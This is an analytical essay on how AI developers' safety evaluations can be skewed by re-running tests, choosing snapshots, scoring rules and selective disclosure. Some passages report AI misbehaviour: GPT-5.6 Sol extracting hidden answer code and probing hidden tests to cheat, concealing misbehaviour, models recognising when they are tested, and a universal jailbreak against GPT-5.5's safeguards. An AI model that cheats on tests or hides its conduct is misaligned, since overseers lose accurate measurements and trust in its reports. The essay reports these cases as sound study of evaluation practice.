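Test tasks fairly often have flaws. A file may be missing, the answer key may be wrong, or the task may have a shortcut that its designers didn't notice. Removing or repairing such tasks improves the test but also changes the score.

Google left out two of RE-Bench's seven problems and five of the 81 tasks in a public set of hacking challenges because they needed internet access, which Google didn't allow for security reasons. The reason was unrelated to how well the model did on them, and Google published both the reason and the number of tasks removed.

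Glazunov and Brand instead repaired a test from another part of CyberSecEval 2, in which the model had to make a program crash. Some of the programs crashed as soon as they read a character that wasn't a letter or a digit, so a model could succeed without finding the intended flaw. After the researchers removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime and 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, so GPT-4 Turbo must have depended on the shortcut much more.

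They had also changed how the test detected crashes, by adding a tool that catches memory errors more consistently. That change doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score for a single attempt with the original prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. So one sound correction raised the score and another lowered it. A developer that made only corrections that lower the score could defend each one and still end up with a test that was too easy to pass.

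This can happen without any bad intent if reviewers look mainly at one kind of result. For its hacking tests, Google examined at least one successful attempt in each testing environment that had one, and a failed attempt only in environments with no successes. This check is good at finding successes the model didn't deserve, but less good at finding failures caused by a broken tool, which produce false passes. On RE-Bench, Google looked at the best, median and worst attempts, which covers both kinds of result. It found no errors in either set of tests that it thought would invalidate the results.

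A fair review would check the same share of solved and unsolved tasks, preferably with reviewers who don't know the total score. The record should list each removed or altered task, the reason, the date and the model's original result on it, so readers can recalculate the score with the task included.

### Refusals and cheating

A result can also depend on how the developer counts refusals. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model reaches the threshold if it solves 20 of 50 tasks, or 40%. It solves 18 and refuses eight. If the developer counts refusals as failures, the score is 36% and the model passes. If the developer excludes them, the score is 18 out of 42, or 43%, and the model fails.

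Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring what an ordinary user will get from the released product, but makes little sense for measuring what the model could do for someone who has got around its refusals. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AISI, therefore describes it as essential to have access to a version that doesn't refuse. If such a version isn't available, the developer can report the number of refusals and the score with and without refusals counted as failures.

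Cheating is harder to deal with, because a model that cheats does complete the task in some sense. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

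METR's usual method treats such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. The interval was so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The model's work was identical in all three calculations. METR didn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

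The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. METR's first estimate of its time horizon was roughly 13 hours, which fell to about six after reviewers disallowed the successes that came from cheating.

Treating cheating as failure is reasonable when testing whether a model can do the intended work, but less obviously right for a safety threshold. Breaking into a test environment to steal the answers is itself a hacking skill, and scoring it as zero lowers the model's measured capability, which makes it more likely to pass. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so rewording a task could change the estimate even under a fixed scoring rule. METR published the result under each rule with examples of the behaviour, which is probably the best way to record it.

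METR did conclude that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on scores from other benchmarks, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also puts the model below the lower threshold, High. The test METR set out to run contributed little to its conclusion, which may well be correct.

### The human baseline and the threshold

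Developers often explain a score by comparing it with what people can do. Google made this comparison in three ways for Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on RE-Bench. After the correction, the card gave an average of 0.73 compared with a good human-written solution. Its main text still put the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average, which looks like a leftover from before the correction. Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), put the model's best solutions at between 50% and 125% of the best expert-written ones. Depending on which percentage they saw, readers could conclude that the model was far behind human experts or that it sometimes beat them.

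A developer can also shift the human baseline by changing who takes part and under what conditions. AISI lists several choices a tester has to make: how expert the participants are, how long they get, whether they can use the internet, and whether they have a reason to try hard. Suppose experts solve 15 of 50 tasks in two hours without the internet, and 30 when they have a full day and can search. A model that solves 20 does better than the experts under the first conditions and much worse under the second. AISI suggests matching the participants' expertise to the risk. If the concern is that a model could make a novice dangerous, the comparison should involve novices. The record should include the conditions the participants worked under, and whether the developer fixed them before seeing the model's score.

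A developer can also have a good reason to change the threshold. When Google switched RE-Bench to the best of several attempts, the new method gave much higher scores for the same model, so any threshold it had set for the old scores would have become too strict and needed raising too. Google compares its results with alert thresholds, early-warning levels that it sets well below the level it considers dangerous, but it describes these as internal. An outsider who sees the average go from 0.15 to 0.73 with no change in the verdict therefore can't check how far the model was from the threshold before or after. They could check if Google disclosed dated copies of the thresholds it used before and after the switch, with the verdict under each.

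AISI tries to avoid the problem by preregistration, writing and approving a test plan before it gets access to the model. The plan covers the tasks, baselines, scoring rules and the kinds of headline claim it expects to make. It also sets out a procedure for developing the prompts and tools, but not the final prompts and settings, because testers have to adapt those to the model. This leaves open one of the choices that can change a score most, as the results from Naptime show. Preregistration considerably reduces the room for adjustment, but testers still have to log what they try afterwards to account for the adjustments it leaves open.

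### Choosing the snapshot

Developers often apply one model version's score to a later version. Google's model card covers two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March and May 2025. For biological weapons, AI research and deception, Google reused the March results. It reran only some of the hacking tests, because hacking was the only area where the March version had reached an alert threshold. The May version solved 22 of 48 challenges, and the March version solved 21.

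Google argues that alert thresholds are far enough below the danger level that a model that stays under them needs no new test until the next scheduled round. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test for every update, but it works less well when an update improves the skill being tested. The May version was significantly better at writing code, scoring 75.6% on one coding benchmark compared with 70.4% in March, and Google didn't repeat the AI research test, which depends heavily on coding.

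Outside testers may also have to rely on earlier snapshots. AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available sooner and resemble the model the developer will release. It acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to define "similar enough".

Developers can also test many versions privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, counted 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when the count included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the platform. The researchers also tried the strategy themselves. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059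 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena, which runs the platform, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But a developer that publishes the higher of the two scores can still move past four competitors without a better model.

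LMArena had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, in which the researchers chose how much variants' scores would differ. The size of the gain depends on that choice, and the paper gives both about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many variants as the platform had capacity for. The true size of the effect is uncertain, but both sides calculated some gain.

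LMArena also argued that the gain fades as people cast new votes. Its leaderboard policy, updated in September 2025, marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Those votes serve as a confirmatory run. Safety tests have no such automatic correction, so the score in a system card stays as it was on release day unless somebody reruns the test.

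### Telling a repair from a model fitted to the test

Training can raise or lower a score on one test without changing much else. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers trained versions of a small model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions similar to those Arena users ask. The version with 70% Arena data in its training mix won 49.9%. The Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and isn't the real leaderboard, but the experiment still shows how closely a model can fit a fixed test when its training data come from the same source.

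A model retrained after failing a safety test can learn to pass that test's tasks without becoming safer, so the re-test needs fresh tasks. To check whether the retraining fixed the underlying problem, the developer should keep the fresh tasks out of the retraining and run both the original and fresh tasks on the old and new snapshots. The numbers below are invented, with 50 tasks in each set and a threshold of 20.

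| Snapshot | Original tasks solved | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 21 | 20 |
| After a real repair | 9 | 10 |
| After fitting to the test | 9 | 19 |

The retrained model scores 9 on the original tasks whether retraining reduced its hacking ability or only fitted it to those tasks. The held-out tasks can distinguish the two cases, but only because the old snapshot also attempted them. Without its score of 20, a low score after retraining could mean that the held-out tasks were harder. The 19 in the bottom row is technically a pass, so a developer that looked only at the threshold could release a model whose hacking ability had hardly changed.

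Held-out tasks should also vary in how closely they resemble the originals. If the original tasks involved attacking C programs, some new tasks could use other C programs, and others could use different languages or kinds of flaw. A model that does badly only on the C programs has lost a narrower ability than the threshold is likely to cover. The developer also needs to repeat the elicitation from scratch, because retraining can make a model respond poorly to the old prompt while leaving the ability intact. AISI includes fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, among its elicitation methods. If a little fine-tuning restores the old score, the ability was still there. That may be tolerable if outsiders can't retrain the model, but it is a serious problem if the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or if someone steals them.

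Retesting a repaired safeguard requires new attacks, just as retesting a model requires new tasks. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's protections against misuse in hacking, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got the model to answer every type of malicious request OpenAI had provided. They then built software to keep applying the pattern throughout a long session. A developer that fixes such a flaw and retests with the same pattern learns only that this pattern no longer works. It needs to give skilled attackers similar time and tools and let them adapt to the fix.

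The result can also depend on who holds the fresh tasks. At Google, evaluators outside the model development team run some of the safety tests. They give the developers general findings but withhold the prompts to prevent overfitting. This protects against accidental overfitting, though both groups still work for the same company. AISI similarly separates the tasks it uses to develop prompts from those it uses for the test, because tuning prompts on the test tasks can exaggerate a model's ability, which makes the model less likely to pass a dangerous-capability test.

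Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a later pass may reflect that recognition. In one Apollo Research evaluation of GPT-5.5, 52% of samples showed at least moderate signs that the model recognised the test.

Repairs to a model's behaviour are especially hard to verify. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional pre-release test can't rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. For this kind of repair, fresh tasks are necessary but may not be enough. An evaluator would also need to know what the developer trained the model to stop doing and how the developer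 measured success.

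## What published safety reports reveal about the tests behind them

To tell whether a developer re-tested a model until it passed, readers need to know how many times the developer ran each test, which snapshots of the model it used, how it decided when to stop, and which results it left out. Some system cards, the reports developers publish with their models, give the number of attempts and describe the snapshots. Readers will find it much harder to learn from a system card when the developer decided to stop or what it didn't report.

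The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. It summarises how each company tested its flagship model for dangerous capabilities. The table below draws on its summaries of the biological, chemical and hacking tests in five cards.

| Model | Did the developer release the version it tested last? | Versions tested | Repeats listed |
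|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | Several snapshots, including some trained not to refuse | 10 attempts per task on one set of hacking challenges, 5 trials for each of 50 types of browser crash |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Several pre-release snapshots, including one that refuses less | 16 attempts per challenge on one hacking test, 3 on another, 16 trials on simulated networks |
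| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | No, but Google described the later changes | With and without Deep Think, a mode for longer reasoning | None |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | The model itself, a version trained not to refuse, and the Meta AI product | None |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Not stated | No variants listed | None |

The summaries don't mention a stopping rule or unreported runs for any of the five models. The Future of Life Institute wasn't looking for either, so a card may contain details that its summary omits. The index lists no biological or hacking evaluations at all for three other models: DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3.

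The table describes practice up to the first half of 2026, and developers have released newer models since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and several Gemini 4 models among that month's releases.

### Attempts at a task and runs of a test

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 is the most informative of the five about attempts. On one set of hacking challenges, OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12, an estimate of the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. With the usual formula, a model that solved a challenge once in 16 attempts would score 75% on it, and one that solved it twice would score 95%. Readers who know that the model had 16 attempts and that the score is for 12 can see that a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model succeeds reliably.

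However, the 16 attempts all belong to one run of the test, so readers can't tell from that number how many times OpenAI ran the whole test. A developer could give a model 16 attempts per challenge on Monday, do the same on Friday, publish only Friday's score and truthfully report 16 attempts.

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, based partly on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. One criterion comes close to requiring developers to disclose how many times they tested a model. For full credit, they have to give a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs behind the published statistics. The standard's example of a full-credit answer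 describes ten full runs with a mean score of 47.3% and a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%.

That criterion covers the runs the developer used, which may be fewer than the runs it made. If a developer ran the test 15 times and averaged the 10 lowest scores, it could report 10 runs and appear to meet the criterion. The confidence interval would also be misleading, because it would reflect only the variation among those 10 runs.

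The Future of Life Institute asks for less than STREAM does. One of its 37 indicators covers how openly companies share the elicitation methods behind their dangerous-capability tests, but the definition doesn't mention the number of attempts. STREAM's criterion would be much more useful if developers also had to state how many runs they started, how many they finished, and how many they included in the published figure.

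### The version behind the score

A developer can also get a better-looking result without re-testing, by testing a model only with its safeguards on, because refusals lower the score on a dangerous-capability test.

For *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI read developers' safety reports and checked whether each covered the model before safeguards, after safeguards, or both. They found that companies rarely reported both, used inconsistent methods, and often described results too vaguely to be useful for policy.

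OpenAI did best, giving detailed results for its o1 model both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but didn't say how often it refused, and gave no results for the version with safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. It noted that the model refused more often than its predecessors but gave no refusal rates. Google also let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restricting the training data, which made the safeguards easy to remove.

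Meta published only one sentence about its tests of whether Llama 3.1 could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in which it said it had detected no meaningful uplift for malicious actors. Readers couldn't tell which version of the model this referred to. In separate hacking tests, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. Alibaba published a brief check of how often Qwen-2 complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek's report on its V3 model had no safety evaluation.

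Bowen and colleagues show why one score isn't enough by comparing the four combinations of dangerous abilities (present or absent) and refusals (strong or weak). A model with dangerous abilities and strong refusals may be safe to offer through a controlled online service, but not to publish as downloadable weights. A model with no dangerous abilities and weak refusals may be safe to release in either form, though its safeguards need work before the developer builds something more capable. If a reader sees only a low score from the version with safeguards, the model could be either of these or the safest kind, which has strong refusals and no dangerous abilities.

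A developer has to test a model both with and without safeguards to know which version is more capable, because the version without them doesn't always score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because training the model not to refuse had damaged its performance.

Practice seems to have improved since that review. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all testing versions that rarely or never refuse requests, according to the Future of Life Institute. This is good for safety, but it also gives developers more scores to choose from. A developer that tests four snapshots, each with and without refusals, has eight scores for every test. STREAM partly addresses this by requiring a report to state which version each score belongs to. If the developer didn't test the released version,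 full credit requires an estimate of how its capabilities differ from the tested version's, though a brief description in words is enough. A developer can meet both requirements without listing every snapshot it tried.

### Stopping rules and thresholds

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers when a developer decided how many runs to make, so readers can't rule out optional stopping even if a report meets all of them.

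The rule for choosing which questions to repeat can bias a test score up or down. STREAM's example of a good answer on elicitation describes a team that gives the model up to three more tries, with reworded prompts, on questions where it first scored low. This raises the score, which makes the model less likely to pass. A team that repeated only high-scoring questions, to check for flukes, would lower the score. Both teams could say they had re-run some questions for quality control.

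For full credit under STREAM, a report must state which scores would indicate a dangerous capability, whether the developer chose those scores before or after the test, and whether it had registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside body. A developer that honestly answers "after" and "no" still gets full credit, because STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests. That is reasonable for a reporting standard, and readers still learn when the thresholds were set, but a high score doesn't mean that the developer set them in advance.

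Companies' safety frameworks could provide a fixed standard for judging test results, since they are public before the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are partly due to missing measures that at least one competitor has already promised.

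The scores are low partly because the frameworks were measured against practices that the other industries had decades to develop. More relevant here, the frameworks leave companies a lot of discretion. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lowered standard without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

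These scores measure written commitments, so even a framework with a perfect score wouldn't show how many times a company ran a test. A precise framework would at least let readers compare the published result with a threshold the company had already set.

That comparison is often impossible because the verdict doesn't depend on a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, concludes that the model can't provide the kind of help with novel biological or chemical weapons that would cross the company's higher threshold. According to the executive summary, this is because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. On AI research, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures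 didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

These judgments may well be sound, and they draw on more evidence than a single test could provide. But a company that combines many results into one judgment can get under a threshold without re-running a test, by giving the unwelcome result less weight. To check for this, a reader would need to know what weights the company had planned to use before it saw the scores. STREAM asks developers to explain how much each evaluation contributed to the conclusion and to describe notable disagreements about the results. This would help, but developers write both explanations after seeing the results.

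### Results left out

Developers publish some unwelcome results. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, and that it got worse at handling long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Meta reported that Muse Spark reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological threats before safeguards were applied.

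Published safety reports don't show whether they include every test the developer ran. Anthropic states that Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded two earlier models "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This claim covers only the reported evaluations, so a reader can't tell from it whether Anthropic ran others.

Readers can detect omitted tasks more easily than omitted runs. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic used a subset of 35 challenges from another for Opus 4.7. Both benchmarks are public, so a reader can find out how many tasks are missing. STREAM also requires a developer that uses part of a test to give the original number of tasks and explain how it chose the subset. A reader can't check for missing runs in the same way, because only the developer knows how many it did.

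One STREAM criterion does apply to unreported tests. It asks developers either to publish results from major variations in the test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that they didn't try any. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking. If a developer answered fully, the criterion could reveal that it had tried a strong prompt and a weak one but published only the weaker result. But the criterion covers only major variations, so developers wouldn't have to disclose ten identical runs or most small changes to the sampling method.

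All of these checks rely on the developer's honesty. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and assumes that official reports are truthful. Its reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, gave Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and failed the other four companies. They found that almost no company had an independent body review its safety evaluations. The grades therefore reflect what companies say about their tests, and a company that chose which results to publish and described them in detail might get a better grade than one that reported all of its results in a few vague paragraphs.

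Some omissions are justified. A detailed account of a biological test could help someone make a weapon. STREAM therefore lets a developer withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes a statement from that party. Bowen and colleagues also suggest sharing full methods and results with government bodies when a company can't publish them. The same arrangement would work for a list of runs, which would usually be much less sensitive than the test questions.

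### Has a developer re-tested a model until it passed?

Published cards can't settle whether a developer repeated a test until its model passed. As in the Monday and Friday example, a developer that did so could publish the same accurate card as one that ran the test once. A card that shows no sign of re-testing is therefore almost no evidence that it didn't happen. Outsiders usually can't repeat the test either, because the tasks are often private and the developer may never release the snapshot it tested.

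Confirming a case would take someone who saw the earlier result, such as an employee, an outside tester with access to the same snapshot, or a regulator that obtained the internal records. McCaslin and colleagues treated the problem as one that might arise in future safety testing. Their examples of companies testing several variants or making selective comparisons came from general benchmarks, where a better score brings publicity.

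Several episodes show how developers behave when tests and release dates conflict, though none involves selective re-testing. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week before the May launch, despite complaints from staff. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the report is right, the company was under pressure to finish on time, which raises concern about how it would treat a bad score. But a one-week schedule also leaves little time to repeat tests, so the more likely problem is that staff miss something or have too little time to consider what they find. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) asks developers to state how long their safety teams had to interpret results before release, and notes that the teams had only hours or days for some past releases.

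Google has faced a claim that it relied on an earlier model's evaluation when it released an updated version of Deep Think. If true, this is another case of testing too little. A developer that can reuse an old pass instead of running a new test has a similar advantage to one that can choose between two scores. When the new version might do worse, the safest commercial decision is not to test it. Google had openly done something similar with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the index's account of Gemini 3.1 Pro draws partly on the safety report for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. To judge whether such reuse is acceptable, a reader needs a recent score from both versions on at least one demanding test.

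The best evidence that developers act on bad results is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to release, after internal tests. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company will retest a model until it passes. But this was a single decision, made when OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach, and it can't show how the company treats a narrow fail that nobody outside knows about.

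OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin, less than two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may be a substantial repair, a separately trained system or something in between, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to release it. To tell a repair from a second try at the same tests, a reader would need the earlier comparison of old and new versions on the original tasks and new ones, and the number of snapshots OpenAI tested in between.

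## Why developers test in private, and how a duty to disclose changes what they test

A simple calculation shows when it would pay a developer to keep re-testing a model until it passed. Suppose a run costs the developer c, a pass is worth V, and the model has probability p of passing. If nobody outside sees the failed runs, another run is worthwhile as long as:

p × V > c

V is what the developer gains by passing now instead of taking its next best option, usually fixing the model and releasing it later.

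### When another run pays

The figures in this example are invented. A run takes a day and costs $100,000 in computing and staff time, each day of delay costs $1 million in lost sales, and a repair takes 30 days. Another run therefore costs $1.1 million, and a pass saves $30 million by avoiding the repair delay, so the developer gains from re-running whenever the chance of a pass is above 3.7%. The unsafe model from the earlier example passes about 21% of the time if the tasks are independent, so each extra run saves $6.2 million on average, before subtracting the cost of the run. This calculation is the same after every failure, so the developer has no reason to stop before the model passes, which takes about five runs on average.

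In the earlier fixed-task example, the unsafe model passed only 3.5% of runs, so one more run would cost slightly more than its expected return. But the developer can run several copies of the test on the same day. Running five costs $1.5 million, including the day's delay, and gives a 16% chance of at least one pass, for an expected return of $4.9 million.

Doubling the cost of delay barely changes the 3.7% figure, because it makes both the run and the repair more expensive. The figure depends most on a run taking a day and a repair taking a month.

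A developer can do this in good faith. Suppose its staff are 90% sure beforehand that they have the safe model from the earlier example. After one failed run, they should still think there is a 45% chance that it is safe, so they can reasonably suspect a fluke and test again. The model is slightly more likely than not to pass the second run. If it does, the staff should be 78% sure, given both results, that it is safe. A regulator that started out equally confident but saw only the pass would be 98% sure.

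Fear of lawsuits, fines and lost reputation can stop a developer from re-running an evaluation, but only if the expected loss is large. In this example, a developer that knew its model was unsafe would still gain from another run unless it expected a release to cost it about $25 million or more. If most of the harm falls on other people, the developer may expect to lose much less than that.

Re-running a failed test helps a developer only because the first failure stays private. One fail and one pass together favour "unsafe" by about 2.5 to 1, so a regulator that saw both would have no reason to accept the pass. Developers also have better reasons for privacy, such as debugging a new test or withholding hazardous details.

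### When silence gives the seller away

Economists have argued that sellers will disclose bad results even without a legal duty. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can hide any fact he has about a product but can't lie. Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

Suppose a regulator knows that every AI developer ran a test five times, but none has published its results. The regulator has to judge them all by the average. Developers with five passes did better than that, so they publish. The average for those still silent then falls, so developers with four passes gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only developers with no passes are silent, and the regulator can then infer their results from their silence.

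It implies that the regulator can set the approval standard where it would if it had run the tests itself, and count every missing run as a fail. But this requires the regulator to know how many runs there were. Milgrom says explicitly that his buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has, but didn't do so himself.

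He studied a buyer who knows how many facts a salesman has but has time to hear only some of them. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A regulator that receives one score can reason the same way if it knows the score is the best of five, and lower the pass mark to compensate.

Unravelling also fails if some sellers have nothing to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points out that a firm with a bad result can stay silent and look like a firm that never ran the test. Buyers will be somewhat suspicious of all silent firms, but not suspicious enough to make every firm with a bad result disclose it.

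### Hidden runs and the standard of evidence

*Disclosure of research results* (Henry, 2009) models a researcher who decides at the start how much research to do, and finds that the researcher may disclose every result even if the audience can't see that amount. The audience can work out what the amount must have been, and treats any missing results as unfavourable. But the researcher has to do more research than if the amount were visible, and ends up worse off. By the same reasoning, a regulator would expect many runs from a developer that can easily afford them, and would distrust a short report.

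A developer that runs tests one at a time can decide after each result whether to run another. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) models a person seeking approval who can do this and then show only the favourable results. Each test has a cost, and the person can't invent a result or prove that a particular test never took place. The decision maker can work out the person's plan, but not how many tests the person ran, because that depended on luck. Three reported passes might be the complete record, or the developer might have left out seven fails.

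Felgenhauer and Schulte show that favourable results from private tests can still be convincing if the tests are accurate enough and the decision maker demands enough of these results. Someone with a false claim gets favourable results less often, becomes more pessimistic with each failure, and may give up before reaching the required number. That number has to rise when approval is more valuable or tests are cheaper. The same results can therefore deserve less trust when the developer has more to gain from approval.

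In a simplified case, the developer already knows whether its model is safe, and the regulator approves the model after seeing a set number of passes. An unsafe model needs about 4.8 runs per pass and a safe one about 1.1. The table shows how many passes the regulator must demand to make seeking approval unprofitable for a developer with an unsafe model, using the invented prices above and two variations.

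| Value of passing now | Cost of a run | Passes the regulator must demand | Average cost to a developer with a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $1.1 million | 6 | $7.1 million |
| $60 million | $1.1 million | 12 | $14.2 million |
| $30 million | $0.1 million (no delay) | 62 | $6.7 million |

In every row, a developer with a safe model spends between a fifth and a quarter of what the pass is worth on proving that it isn't cheating. With a complete record of runs, it could prove this far more cheaply, because two typical runs of the safe model would be enough under the betting method described earlier.

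Felgenhauer and Schulte also consider a limit on how many results the applicant can present. If the stakes are high or tests are cheap, no evidence within the limit will persuade a sensible decision maker. A system card that gives one score for each test is an extreme version of this limit. If the regulator should require six passes but the card can report only one, the regulator shouldn't rely on it, however low the score.

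Requiring more passes works only if each run adds new evidence and the applicant can't manipulate it, and a regulator can't safely assume either for AI evaluations. A developer with a weak enough prompt can produce 62 passes as easily as six, and repeating the same tasks adds little information after the first few runs. A regulator that relied on a high number of passes would also need to control the test's set-up.

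### Some arguments for leaving tests private

In some models, hidden testing helps the decision maker because it makes her harder to convince. In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the applicant design each test as well as hide it. They find that hidden testing persuades the decision maker less often than public testing but gives her better information. Herresthal (2020) also finds conditions under which the decision maker does better when testing is hidden.

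To benefit in this way, a regulator would have to work out how much testing to expect from each developer and refuse approval when the evidence fell short. That is difficult when it doesn't know what a run costs or how many the developer can afford. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) examines this kind of uncertainty. In its model, an applicant publicly commits to one test and can then run more in secret, up to a limit that only the applicant knows. If the audience is uncertain enough about that limit and the applicant could gain by choosing among the results, the applicant does worse than it would if it could rule out the extra tests. So a regulator may still doubt a confirmatory run that a developer announced beforehand, and the developer could gain from being able to prove that it ran no others.

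Even when every result is public, the developer still decides when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) studies an applicant who gathers costly evidence step by step and passes it on to an evaluator, as a drug company does with a regulator. The applicant has no reason to continue once it has just enough evidence for approval. A regulator that wants a margin of safety therefore has to commit to requiring more evidence than would barely convince it.

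Henry and Ottaviani also find that giving the applicant authority over the decision is best for society when gathering evidence is costly enough. This is a poor argument for leaving release decisions to AI developers when the evidence comes from automated tests, which cost little compared with the value of a flagship model. It applies better to studies in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, which can each take months.

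### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that a company can avoid disclosing a bad result by not running the test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer is considering an optional test with a 70% chance of a good result, which would bring in $3 million of extra business. A bad result would cost it $4 million if it became public. If the developer can keep a bad result quiet at no cost, the test is worth $2.1 million. If it has to publish either way, the test is worth $0.9 million. The developer will therefore run a test that costs $1 million if disclosure is voluntary, but not if it is compulsory.

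In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms can pay to learn how much harm their products will cause, and the price differs from firm to firm. A duty to disclose gives customers better information about whatever firms learn, and it stops customers from being too suspicious of firms that never tested. But it also leads fewer firms to test. Society may be better off with or without the duty, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

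The extra information that customers get under voluntary disclosure is all favorable, because firms hide the bad results. This makes the objection weaker for AI safety thresholds than for ordinary products. Buyers who learn that a product is safer than they thought can benefit by using it more, but a regulator checking for a dangerous capability mostly needs to know about the failures.

However, the model leaves out one of the best reasons to test in private, which is that an AI developer can repair its product after a bad result. The firms in the model can't. If a duty to disclose stops a developer from running an optional test, the developer may never discover a flaw it would have quietly fixed. The objection to such a duty is therefore strongest for early exploratory runs, whose main purpose is to find problems, and weaker for the final test of a model that the developer is about to release.

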